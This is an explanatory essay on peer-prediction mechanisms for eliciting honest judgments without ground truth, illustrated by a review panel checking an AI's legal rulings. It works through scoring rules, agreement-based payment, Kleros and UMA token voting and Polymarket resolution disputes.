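# Peer Prediction and Truth Elicitation Without Ground Truth

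## The problem of scoring judgments that cannot be checked

Peer prediction is a family of methods for getting honest, careful judgments from people when nobody can check those judgments against a correct answer. For example, someone who asks fifty buyers whether a product is good has no answer key and can only compare the answers with one another. Peer prediction uses that comparison to decide how much to pay each buyer. Economists and computer scientists have designed many such schemes since the early 2000s, and *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 of them. Statisticians have related methods that involve no payment and estimate which answers in an existing set are probably right.

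Suppose a panel of reviewers oversees an AI that interprets law. The AI applies a founding text, such as an association's charter, to a dispute and issues a ruling. Each reviewer reads the charter, the case file and the ruling, then reports whether the ruling is faithful to the charter (F) or departs from it (D). The organiser wants to pay careful reviewers more than careless ones, but has no correct answers to check their reports against.

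Similar arrangements already exist. The American Arbitration Association and its international arm announced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). A human arbitrator reviews the AI's outcome, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. As of March 2026, the system had not issued an award. AI developers also write constitution-like principles for their models, and someone has to judge whether a response complies. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues tested a panel of interpreters on 5,000 scenarios drawn from chatbot conversations. The panel's verdicts became significantly more consistent when the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules or prescribed how to interpret them. But a panel can become more consistent without being right more often, and measuring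 disagreement doesn't show whether its accuracy has improved.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, a critique of using language models to interpret law, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) wrote that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning." Arbel and Hoffman (2026) responded in *Generative Gap Filling* by creating one from real contracts. They hid a term that the parties had negotiated and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay readers recovered the hidden term about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%.

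The method works because contract lawyers broadly agree that interpretation aims at what the parties intended, and these parties had written their intention down. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that statutory and constitutional law has no such agreed aim, but they suggest that the method might extend to statutes. It would be harder to apply to the panel. An experimenter could hide a clause of the charter and ask the AI to guess it, but guessing what the drafters wrote is a different skill from applying it to a dispute they never imagined.

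### Three things "true" can mean

Suppose the charter forbids expelling a member without a hearing, and the AI rules that an exchange of letters counts as a hearing. One reviewer reads the file, concludes that the letters do not count, and reports D. Her report is true in one sense if it is honest, meaning that it states what she concluded, even if she misread the file.

Her report may also match a fact about the case. Perhaps the drafters used "hearing" to mean a meeting in person, and the minutes that recorded this were lost in a fire. What they meant is a fact whether or not anyone can now recover it.

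The ruling's legal correctness depends on whether the charter, properly interpreted, requires a meeting in person. The minutes might not settle that, because a reader who holds that the words of a text govern, whatever its drafters had in mind, could accept everything in the minutes and still uphold the AI's ruling. Theorists also disagree about what legal interpreters should look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* lists the linguistic meaning of the text, the text's contribution to the content of the law, and the best resolution of disputes as rival candidates.

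Some philosophers doubt that it means anything to call a legal interpretation correct. Pierluigi Chiassoni argues that interpreting a legal provision means making a value-laden decision, which cannot be true or false. Endicott (2022), in *Legal Misinterpretation*, agrees that interpretation involves values but argues that an interpretation is still wrong when the arguments for it are weaker than the arguments for a rival. Nobody can seriously doubt, for instance, that a salary counts as income under English tax law.

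Endicott's harder example is the *Anisminic* case of 1969. Parliament had provided that no court could question the determinations of a compensation commission, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, overruled one by three votes to two. Endicott calls this a misinterpretation, though he admits that the label is controversial. If he is right, even a top court's final decisions would be an imperfect standard for scoring reviewers' judgments. In Chiassoni's view, reviewers can be honest and can be accurate about what the drafters meant, but there is no further legal truth for them to find.

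A payment scheme can reward honesty, accuracy about a fact, or legal correctness without rewarding the other two, so we need to check which of these each mechanism rewards.

### Signals, reports and equilibrium

A reviewer's signal is what she privately concludes after examining a case. Her report is what she tells the organiser, and it need not match her signal. A mechanism is the organiser's rule for what to ask and how to pay reviewers based on their answers. Each reviewer has a strategy, a plan for what to report after each possible signal, such as "report what I concluded" or "always write F".

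A set of strategies is an equilibrium when no reviewer can expect to gain by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. The same mechanism can have both truthful and uninformative equilibria. In a truthful equilibrium, all reviewers report their own signals. In an uninformative equilibrium, the reports carry no information about the case, as when everyone writes F without opening the file.

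*Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) defines the setting as one in which participants have no stake in what the organiser does with their answers, so they care only about their pay. The pay cannot depend on the true state of the world, because the organiser never observes it. For legal review, it is a strong assumption that participants have no stake. A reviewer who wants the expelled member reinstated has a motive to report D whatever she concluded, and Lehmann notes that people who care about the final decision behave very differently and need different mechanisms.

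Much of the theory also assumes a common prior, meaning that all participants start with the same probabilities about cases and about one another's signals. For the panel, suppose that a ruling is faithful with probability 0.9 and that each reviewer perceives it correctly with probability 0.8. Suppose also that the reviewers' errors are unrelated once the truth about the ruling is fixed, an assumption called conditional independence. This setup models faithfulness as a fact with two possible values. Calculations based on it cannot establish whether that fact is also the legally correct answer.

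The probability that a ruling departs and the reviewer perceives D is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that a ruling is faithful and she mistakenly perceives D is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. She therefore perceives D in 26% of cases, and when she does, the probability that the ruling departs is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31.

So a reviewer who perceives D should still think the ruling is probably faithful. Honest reporting still means reporting D, because the organiser already knows that most rulings are faithful and wants to learn what the reviewer perceived in this particular file. If reviewers reported their best guess instead, they would all write F every time, and the panel would never flag anything.

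### What an answer key would buy

The payment problem has a clean solution when the outcome becomes known later, as in weather forecasting. Suppose a meteorologist believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes a natural but poor scheme that pays *p* when it rains and 1 − *p* when it stays dry, where *p* is the stated chance of rain. An honest forecast of 0.7 earns an expected 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but claiming to be certain of rain earns an expected 0.7, so the scheme rewards exaggeration.

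The logarithmic score replaces those amounts with their natural logarithms, ln *p* if it rains and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. The scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Stated chance of rain | Expected pay, simple scheme | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.58 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | minus infinity |

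The logarithmic score rewards honesty because it heavily penalises confident forecasts that turn out wrong. A forecaster who believes an event has probability *q* and states *p* expects a score of *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope in *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is below *q*, zero when they are equal and negative when *p* is above *q*, so the expected score peaks only at the true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper and trace the idea back at least to 1952. The organiser can multiply the score by any positive number, and add a fixed sum to keep typical payments above zero, without changing which forecast is best.

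This guarantee is stronger than an equilibrium because the meteorologist does best by being honest whatever other forecasters do, provided she wants to maximise her average pay. Lehmann therefore advises against comparing people with one another whenever the truth is available.

Without the outcome, the organiser cannot tell whether to pay ln *p* or ln(1 − *p*), so the scheme stops working. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) lists several ways this can happen, all of which could affect the panel. There may be no objective outcome, which is Chiassoni's view of legal correctness. The relevant fact may exist but not be publicly available, like the lost minutes. The outcome may depend on the reports themselves, as it would if a D from the panel struck the ruling down. Or a court may settle the point twenty years from now, too late for the payment to motivate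 anyone.

The organiser still has the other reviewers' reports. In an excerpt from their book *Noise*, which appeared as Maria Shriver's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein compare this position to looking at a shooting target from behind. An observer can see how widely a team's shots scatter but, without seeing the bull's-eye, cannot tell how far they landed from it.

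A reviewer paid a flat $100 a case would earn the same for reporting F, reporting D or tossing a coin. She would have no reason to lie, but also no reason to read the file if reading takes any effort. Miller and colleagues point out that when reports do not affect pay, every set of strategies is an equilibrium. Honest reporting is one of them, but reviewers have no financial incentive to stick to it, so a mild wish to be nice or a fear of retaliation is enough to make them misreport.

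An answer key would solve the effort problem too. Under the logarithmic score, a reviewer who skips the file does best by stating the prior, a 0.9 chance that the ruling is faithful, which gives her an expected score of −0.325. A reviewer who reads the file can state 0.97 after perceiving F and 0.69 after perceiving D, which raises her expected score to −0.252. The gain is about 0.073 points a case, or $73 if the organiser pays $1,000 a point.

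### Several reviewers at once

The problem so far has been elicitation, or giving people a reason to report honestly. Aggregation is a separate problem, which is to infer the most likely answer from reports already collected. In the panel example, the odds that a ruling is faithful start at 9 to 1. Each honest F multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each honest D divides them by 4. After one D the odds are 9 to 4, so the ruling is still probably faithful. After Ds from two reviewers they are 9 to 16, so a departure is more likely.

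That calculation assumes that the organiser knows how accurate the reviewers are and that the reviewers did the work. When their accuracy is unknown, methods such as the Dawid-Skene model estimate it from the pattern of reports. But if ten reviewers collect a flat fee and write F without examining the ruling, the same formula still gives odds of more than nine million to one in favour of that ruling.

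Without an answer key, the organiser has to use the correlation between reviewers' signals to give them a reason to read. Two reviewers both perceive F if the ruling is faithful and both are right, or if it departs and both are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.58. Both perceive D with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.10. The first perceives F and the second D with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the reverse is equally likely.

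| | Second reviewer perceives F | Second reviewer perceives D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer perceives F | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| First reviewer perceives D | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

One reviewer's signal therefore changes the probability of another's, and peer prediction depends on this change. If the first reviewer perceives F, the chance that the second perceives D is 0.16 / 0.74, or about 0.216. If the first perceives D, that chance rises to 0.10 / 0.26, or about 0.385.

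But 0.385 is still less than half, so a reviewer who perceives D and trusts her colleague to be honest should expect that colleague to report F. If the organiser pays her only for matching her colleague's report, she will earn more on average by reporting F too.

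## Paying reviewers for agreeing with one another

The simplest mechanism that needs no answer key pays people for giving the same answer. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish named this approach output agreement in 2008. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) defines it broadly as two people answering the same question separately, with each earning more the closer their answers are. If the possible reports are F and D, closeness is just whether the two reports match. For two transcripts of a recording, the organiser could measure closeness by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other.

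Suppose the organiser pairs up the reviewers and pays each $10 when their reports match. A reviewer who perceives D, and whose colleague is honest, then expects $3.85 from reporting D (a 0.385 chance of a match) and $6.15 from reporting F. If she perceives F instead, reporting F has a 0.784 chance of a match. F is therefore her best report whatever she perceives, so the payment gives her no reason to open the file.

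| First reviewer | Second reviewer | Chance of a match | First reviewer's expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.68 | $6.80 |
| Always F | Honest | 0.74 | $7.40 |
| Always F | Always F | 1.00 | $10.00 |

Her colleague can do the same calculation. Once both always write F, neither can gain by changing, so they are in an uninformative equilibrium. It pays them $3.20 more per case than honest reporting did.

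A larger panel makes things slightly worse. If the organiser compares her report with the majority of a large honest group, which would nearly always be right, a report of D matches only about 31% of the time.

When reviewers are right 80% of the time, honest reporting is an equilibrium only if between 20% and 80% of rulings are faithful. If half are faithful, a reviewer who perceives D has a 68% chance that an honest colleague will agree. Outside that range, a single reviewer's signal is too weak to overturn what everyone believed before reading the file. An AI interpreter good enough to use will probably be faithful more than 80% of the time, and the panel is there to find its rare departures.

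### What agreement can elicit

Output agreement can still produce useful information. In the ESP game (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004), two players see the same image, separately type words that describe it, and score points when both type the same word. The game has collected labels for more than 100 million images. But a player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player may not know what a woodcock is.

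Waggoner and Chen conclude that the knowledge a game like this can elicit from players who think strategically is common knowledge. This means that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. If both can always tell dogs from other things, whether the picture shows a dog is common knowledge. Whether it shows a dachshund is not common knowledge if one player cannot tell dachshunds from other dogs, even when the other player is certain.

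They prove that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which both players give the answer that their common knowledge supports, provided that pay falls strictly as the answers move apart. In this equilibrium, both players reason from the same facts and reach the same answer, so either would earn less by giving a different one. The result holds for any question and any distribution of knowledge between the players.

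Suppose the AI quotes a clause that the charter does not contain, and every reviewer on the panel can see this at a glance and knows that the others can too. Common knowledge then supports D, and paying for agreement will elicit it. But if the AI subtly misreads the word "hearing", one reviewer may catch the error and another may not. All errors in the panel example are of this subtle kind. The reviewers' only common knowledge is that 90% of rulings are faithful, which supports F every time, so the equilibrium that the theorem guarantees is the uninformative one in which everyone reports F.

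Waggoner and Chen prove that no mechanism can guarantee to elicit more than common knowledge unless its designer assumes something about what participants know. Suppose a specialist can see a difference between two files that look identical to her colleague. Her pay depends only on her report and her colleague's, and her colleague behaves the same way for both files. Whichever report pays her best for one file therefore pays her best for the other, so the organiser cannot give her a strict incentive to report the difference.

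An organiser who knows something about the reviewers can escape this limit. For example, the organiser could pay $20 for a match on D and $10 for a match on F. A reviewer who perceives D then expects $7.69 from reporting D and $6.15 from reporting F, while one who perceives F expects $7.84 from reporting F and $4.32 from reporting D. Honesty is now an equilibrium, but only because the organiser knew the true probabilities when setting the payments. If 97% of rulings were faithful instead of 90%, a reviewer who perceived D would again expect to earn more by reporting F with the same payments.

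The new prices also tempt reviewers to ignore the cases, since two people who write D on every case collect $20 each time. Waggoner and Chen's second negative result is that uninformative equilibria are virtually unavoidable. If everyone ignores their signals, the payment rule becomes an ordinary game in which players pick reports. Any game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium, and an equilibrium of this simpler game is an uninformative equilibrium of the original mechanism. That equilibrium need not be profitable, though, and some later mechanisms pay nothing for blind agreement.

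Reviewers can settle on a wrong answer without conspiring. In an example from Waggoner and Chen, two players must say whether A or B is more likely to be correct, and they earn money only if their answers match. The players start from honesty, reason carefully about each other, and arrive at the same wrong answer.

| State of the world | Probability | Correct answer | What the first player can tell | What the second player can tell |
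|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | A | It is state 1 | It is state 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 0.35 | B | It is state 2 or 3 | It is state 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | B | It is state 2 or 3 | It is state 3 |

An honest second player says A in states 1 and 2, because A is slightly more likely there. In state 2 or 3, the first player knows that B is correct, but she expects the second player to say A with probability 0.35 / 0.60, or about 0.58, so she says A too. She therefore says A in every state, and the second player's best reply is to do the same. As a result, both players say A in state 3 even though both know that the answer is B.

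Waggoner and Chen show that this can happen even when the answer the players settle on is almost never correct. If players instead estimate an average and lose money in proportion to the squared distance between their estimates, the same back-and-forth reasoning leads to the common-knowledge answer. It is not guaranteed to do so when they choose between F and D.

### Focal points

When a game has several equilibria, the players need a way to settle on one. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal, according to *Kleros* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021). People choose the booth because they expect others to, even though it is no better a meeting place than any other. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

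A focal point depends on who is playing. *Guessing Is Not Judging* (Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel, 2026) poses the same puzzle and suggests that many people would pick Times Square. Someone who had read that paper might well go to a different place from someone who had read the other account.

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed using focal points to establish facts. In his design, called SchellingCoin, holders of a digital token vote in secret on a question such as whether it rained in Paris this morning. Voters in the majority gain 10% of their holdings and voters in the minority lose 10%. Each voter should vote for the truth because they expect the others to do the same. Two systems have since put versions of this idea into practice.

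### Kleros and UMA

Kleros is an online court for agreements that run as programs on Ethereum. Its designers, Lesaege and colleagues, give the example of Alice, who hires Bob to build a website and is unhappy with the result. Their contract names Kleros as arbitrator and holds Bob's fee until the dispute is over. People who want to be jurors deposit a token called PNK in a specialised court, such as one for website quality. Kleros then draws jurors at random, and a bigger deposit gives a person a better chance of being drawn.

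In the example, three jurors read the evidence and have three days to decide. Each first submits her vote in scrambled form, so nobody can read it and she cannot later claim to have voted differently. When voting closes, the jurors reveal their votes and the program checks them against the scrambled versions. The option with the most votes wins. Jurors who chose another option lose a fixed deposit, and jurors who chose the winning option share those deposits and the fees. A juror who never reveals her vote loses at least as much. If someone appeals, a larger jury hears the case, and the final result determines who gets paid in every earlier round.

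Ast, George and colleagues report in *Decentralized justice* that the court had decided more than 1,500 disputes by 2023. The review was written mostly by members of the Kleros cooperative.

Lesaege and colleagues calculate how large the fees and deposits must be for honest work to be an equilibrium. They assume that a juror who skips the evidence picks the winning side no more often than one who studies it. The panel example violates that assumption. Suppose three reviewers are paid under Kleros's rule, each with a $10 fee and a $20 deposit at risk, and there are no appeals. If all three are honest, each votes with the majority 84% of the time and earns an average of $10 a case. If one of them starts writing F without reading, she votes with the majority 90% of the time and earns $11.80. If only half of all rulings were faithful, she would earn just $4.60 this way. So the payments can make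 reading worthwhile in a court that hears evenly matched disputes, but they may not on a panel that checks every ruling of a fairly reliable AI.

UMA is a token-voting system that has settled disputes on Polymarket, a platform where people bet on events. When a bet is due, somebody proposes an outcome. UMA's *FAQs* explain that the proposal stands if nobody disputes it within a set period. Otherwise, holders of the UMA token vote. To take part, they must lock up, or "stake", their tokens, and their influence is proportional to their stake. They get 24 hours to submit hidden votes and another 24 to reveal them.

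UMA's *DVM 2.0* gives the thresholds and penalties. At least 5 million tokens must vote, and holders of 65% of all staked tokens must agree, or the question goes to another round. A holder loses 0.1% of her stake for each wrong vote, and holders on the winning side share the proceeds. UMA tells voters that the correct vote is whatever "the consensus of voters chose", so a wrong vote is one that differs from the consensus. Someone with 10,000 tokens therefore loses 10 for a wrong vote and, if a tenth of the votes are wrong, gains about 1.1 for a right one. Missing a vote costs as much as getting it wrong, so she can't avoid the risk by skipping a question she is unsure about.

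These arrangements may change. Smith (2026), in *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets*, reported that Polymarket was testing a rebuilt system with "modular oracles" in October 2026. An oracle is a source of outside facts for a blockchain.

### Why the operators expect honesty

Lesaege and colleagues argue that honesty and fairness are the focal point in Kleros. A juror votes for what she thinks is fair because she expects the other jurors to do so, and they expect the same of her. They concede that many questions have no answer that everyone would pick, but reply that Schelling found some options more popular than others even in those cases, and that honest jurors can lose occasionally as long as they come out ahead overall.

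Sharma, a member of the cooperative, defended the court in *Kleros* against a critic who had compared its task to picking a number at random. He pointed out that jurors have evidence and a written policy to work from, so some answers will seem fairer to them than others. He also complained that critics had not shown that such juries reach unjust decisions, and he endorsed the critic's proposal to test them against ordinary juries.

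But the designers themselves, Lesaege and colleagues, prove that under a planned voting rule, a juror who doesn't expect to affect the result can do no better than to rank the options by their chance of winning. They call a juror who votes this way "Schelling-honest". A Schelling-honest juror who thinks Bob is in the right but expects the jury to side with Alice votes for Alice.

UMA relies on secret voting. Its paper *The Power of Blind Consensus* (2025) argues that voters who cannot see one another's votes must rely on their own reading of the facts. UMA also says its system has resolved more than 55,000 questions, 98.2% of them without a dispute. Those undisputed questions never reached a vote, so they aren't evidence of whether the voting works. UMA has no independent answers against which to check the other 1.8%, about 1,000 questions.

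Secrecy doesn't stop every bribe either. Suppose that voting with the majority pays $10 and voting against it pays nothing. A briber promises $11 to anyone who votes for a false answer, but only if that answer loses. Backing the false answer now pays $10 if it wins and $11 if it loses, while backing the truth pays $10 if it wins and nothing if it loses. Everyone does better by backing the false answer, so it wins and the briber pays nobody. The briber can wait until the votes are revealed to check them, so this attack gets around UMA's argument that bribery fails because votes can't be checked before then. Ast and colleagues write that the attack costs much more where winners share the losers' deposits, as in Kleros.

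### A suit and a permanent peace

Some Polymarket disputes are about what a word means, which makes them fairly close to the panel's work. In June 2025 bettors had bet more than $14 million on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the Ukrainian president, would wear a suit that month. He then attended a NATO summit in a black blazer, a collared shirt and suit trousers. DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* sets out the arguments on both sides. Most news outlets had called the outfit a suit, and one UMA community member argued that the market's rules made the media's view decisive. Others objected that the jacket was too stylised and that Zelenskyy wore no tie.

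The second camp also had something like a precedent. Zelenskyy had worn a similar outfit in May, and UMA's voters had decided then that it was not a suit. One member argued that the answer should be the same because nothing had changed.

A judge might follow an earlier decision because it has legal authority or because like cases deserve like treatment. The earlier decision also helps a token holder predict the vote, because the other voters know about it and know that everyone else does too. This gives her a further reason to follow it, which would be just as strong if the decision had been a mistake.

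A year later, a much larger sum depended on the word "permanent". Polymarket offered bets on whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal" by various dates, including 15 June 2026. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that the rules required an agreement to indicate explicitly that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease". Explicitly temporary agreements did not count.

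On 14 June the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding that declared an "immediate and permanent end of military operations", but they also agreed to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Three days later President Trump told reporters that if he didn't like it, "we'll go back to shooting at them". Someone proposed "Yes" as the answer, others challenged it, and the question went to UMA's voters.

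They chose "Yes". Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reports total trading of $478.91 million across all the dates. About $260 million of that was in markets affected by the dispute over "permanent", including $177.37 million in the 15 June market. A group of losing bettors threatened to sue, and Polymarket did not respond to their complaints or to the reporters.

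The bettors objected first that the memorandum was only a step towards peace. A later prediction market, Struct's *Will the UNSC adopt a resolution endorsing the final US Iran deal*, offers them some support, because its rules describe the "final deal" as still to come. But the original bet was on an explicit and lasting end to hostilities, and governments can declare one before they settle everything else. Both readings are defensible. They also objected that the deadline had been missed. The rules required an official signing or unequivocal public confirmation from both governments by 15 June, and the official signing took place on 17 June. Supporters of "Yes" pointed to earlier statements from both sides, but the bettors denied that these amounted to confirmation.

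The bettors also blamed the voting itself. One of them, who had lost about $2,300, analysed the vote and concluded that the largest of 565 participants held 16.7% of the voting power and the top seven, who all voted "Yes", held 50.3%. Those figures are a losing bettor's own work, but Bloomberg found similar concentration, with nine wallets controlling more than half of the tokens used in dispute votes (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*).

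The seven people may not have decided the outcome. While the vote was still open, The Block reported that more than 99% of the voting power had gone to "Yes". If the final count was similar, about 98% of the votes from everyone else also went to "Yes", so it would still have led without the seven.

That near-unanimity is hard to interpret because two explanations would produce the same 99%. The voters may have read the memorandum and found the answer clear. But small holders lose money by disagreeing with the result, so those who know that a few wallets carry half the votes also have good reason to guess what those wallets will do and vote the same way.

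The allegation of conflicts of interest is more serious. According to Ynetnews, UMA cannot stop people from voting on markets they have bet on. The same bettor's analysis linked at least three wallets that had bet on "Yes" to votes for "Yes", though this doesn't prove that their owners voted against their honest view. Still, the temptation is real, because a holder with a million tokens loses only 1,000 of them for a wrong vote, and a large bet could easily be worth more.

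UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News during the suit dispute that he had seen no evidence of collusion. He argued that holders want their tokens to keep their value, and that a manipulated system would make them worthless. UMA makes this argument more cautiously in its *DVM 2.0 FAQ*, conceding that attackers could probably still sell their tokens for something after a successful attack. This is one reason it makes holders wait seven days to withdraw their tokens.

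### Guessing and judging

Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel doubt that honesty is the focal point in cases like these. They argue that parties usually settle when the right answer is obvious, so the disputes that reach a vote tend to be ones on which reasonable people disagree. Appealing to fairness doesn't help, because fairness is often what the parties disagree about. Even when a focal point exists, it may be what they call a phony one. If voters believe that most other voters share a prejudice or a mistaken reading, each has a reason to vote accordingly, and a wrong result can be stable.

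Kleros allows appeals so that a mistaken majority can be overturned. In the earlier example of three reviewers with $10 fees and $20 deposits, if two side with a wrong answer and a larger jury overturns it on appeal, the third collects all the fees and both deposits, $70 in total. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. It gives a dissenter a strong reason to vote for the answer she believes is right, as long as she expects someone to appeal and the larger jury to agree with her. If she expects the larger jury to make the same mistake, she should still vote with the majority.

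Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel also object that Kleros jurors and UMA voters have a financial reason to predict one another's votes, whereas an arbitrator asks which answer the facts and the law best support. This objection would apply even if the votes always came out right. Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel conclude that the decisions are guesses and should not count as arbitral awards, which courts in more than 170 jurisdictions can enforce under the New York Convention of 1958.

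They also argue that these systems replace deliberation with counting, but voters discuss cases more than that suggests. According to Sharma, Kleros jurors publish their analyses and debate cases in chat groups. UMA's voters argue on Discord before they vote. Through discussion, voters can explain what they have noticed to the others. They also learn which way the vote is likely to go, which weakens UMA's claim that each voter decides alone.

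Paying for agreement can be a problem even if the panel's organiser doesn't care whether reviewers are judging or guessing, so long as they flag the right rulings. Suppose one reviewer notices, in a clause her colleagues will probably skim, that the charter's drafters used "hearing" to mean a meeting in person. If she can't talk to her colleagues and there is no appeal, the payment gives her a reason to keep the discovery to herself.

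## Peer prediction: scoring a report by what it implies about another

A reviewer on the panel is always more likely to match her colleague by reporting F. But if she perceives D, she puts the chance that her colleague also perceives D at 0.385, compared with 0.216 if she perceives F. In 2005 Miller and colleagues published a payment scheme based on this difference and called it the peer-prediction method. The organiser treats each report as a forecast of another reviewer's report and pays according to how good the forecast was.

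### Turning a report into a forecast

The reviewer only has to write F or D. The organiser picks a colleague who reviewed the same ruling and uses known probabilities to work out what an honest reviewer with that report would expect the colleague to say. A proper scoring rule then scores this forecast, with the colleague's actual report as the outcome. If the reviewer reports *a* and her colleague reports *b*, the logarithmic version gives her

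score = ln *g*(*b* | *a*),

where *g*(*b* | *a*) is the probability that one reviewer perceives *b* when another has perceived *a*. For the panel, *g*(F | F) is 0.58 / 0.74, and its logarithm is −0.244. The other scores follow in the same way.

| | Colleague reports F | Colleague reports D |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports F | −0.244 | −1.531 |
| Reviewer reports D | −0.486 | −0.956 |

A reviewer who reports D scores better when her colleague disagrees and reports F. This is because the organiser treats her D as a prediction that the colleague will probably report F, but with less confidence than usual. Reporting F implies a more confident prediction of F, which scores very badly if the colleague reports D.

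| | Expected score from reporting F | Expected score from reporting D |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer perceives F | −0.522 | −0.587 |
| Reviewer perceives D | −0.739 | −0.666 |

Reporting honestly now gives the reviewer a higher expected score after either signal, even though D is still the rarer answer. The argument works for any strictly proper scoring rule. If the colleague is honest, the colleague's report is an event to forecast, like tomorrow's rain, and the reviewer's expected score is highest when the organiser scores her on her true belief about that report. If she reports her signal honestly, the organiser uses that belief.

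The two signals must lead to different forecasts, a condition called stochastic relevance. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, prove that every mechanism needs a version of this condition. If a reviewer would have the same expectations about everyone else after either signal, no payment can give her a strict incentive to report which one she saw, however much the organiser knows.

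Miller and colleagues also show that the organiser can cover the cost of reading by scaling up all the scores, but on the panel this is expensive. A reviewer whose colleagues are honest averages −0.578 if she always writes F and −0.560 if she reads the file and reports honestly. Reading gains her about 0.019 points a case, roughly a quarter of the 0.073 she would gain if she were scored against an answer key. If reading a file costs her $100 of time, the organiser must pay about $5,300 a point. Subtracting a fixed sum can lower the average payment, but the highest and lowest payments for a single case would still be about $6,800 apart.

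With swings that large, a reviewer who dislikes risk might perceive F but report D because it is the safer bet. Miller and colleagues suggest paying in lottery tickets, so that a better score means a better chance of winning a fixed prize. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) takes up the same idea.

### What the organiser has to know

To fill in the score table, the organiser needs to know how often rulings are faithful and how accurate reviewers are. The reviewers must also share the organiser's beliefs about both, or the organiser's forecasts will differ from the ones the reviewers would make.

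With the scores above, a reviewer does better by reporting D whenever she thinks her colleague's chance of reporting D is above 0.296. That cut-off lies between her estimates of that chance after perceiving F (0.216) and after perceiving D (0.385), so she does better by reporting what she perceives. But suppose the AI has improved, and the reviewers know that 96% of its rulings are now faithful, while the organiser still assumes 90%. A reviewer who perceives D then puts the chance that her colleague reports D at only 0.286. Her expected score is −0.612 if she reports F and −0.620 if she reports D, so she reports F whatever she perceives.

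The opposite can happen if the organiser overestimates the reviewers. If they are right 70% of the time rather than the 80% the organiser assumes, a reviewer who perceives F believes her colleague has a 0.318 chance of reporting D, and she should report D herself.

A different scoring rule would move the cut-off, but any payment based on one colleague's report has one. In *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments* (2007), Jurca and Faltings designed the cheapest payments that tolerate some error in the assumed beliefs. Allowing for even small errors can make honest reports much more expensive to obtain.

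Miller and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes (2012) object in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* that if people rated honestly in the past without the mechanism, there was no problem to solve, and if they didn't, their ratings can't be used to estimate the right probabilities. For the panel, the organiser could avoid this by paying trusted experts to review a sample of old rulings, if experts can agree on what counts as faithful.

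A reviewer may also know something that neither F nor D expresses. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on an interdisciplinary panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. She may misreport her own opinion to improve the organiser's forecast of theirs. Similarly, the reviewer who found the drafters' definition of "hearing" in a clause that others skim is sure that the ruling departs from the charter. But if she thinks her colleague has only a 0.2 chance of reporting D, she still earns more by writing F. So peer prediction fixes the bias against rare answers, but it may not reward a discovery that others will miss.

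As a remedy, Miller and colleagues suggest asking about every aspect that would help predict another person's report. The organiser could ask separately whether the ruling fits the charter's ordinary wording and whether it fits the drafters' definitions. This helps only if the organiser thinks of the right questions in advance.

### When reviewers coordinate

Suppose everyone always writes F. Each reviewer then scores −0.244, higher than the average of −0.560 when everyone is honest, and doesn't have to do the reading. A reviewer who switched to D would score −0.486, so nobody can gain by switching, and this is an uninformative equilibrium.

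Because reviewers might collude, Miller and colleagues suggest balancing the budget by making each reviewer pay another reviewer's score, so that the group as a whole can't make money. But then honest reporting and always writing F both earn zero on average, and only honest reviewers have to read the files. They also suggest choosing each reviewer's comparison colleague at random after the reports are in, and hiring an outside expert when the ratings look suspicious. Random selection makes it harder for two friends to help each other, but it doesn't help when everybody writes F.

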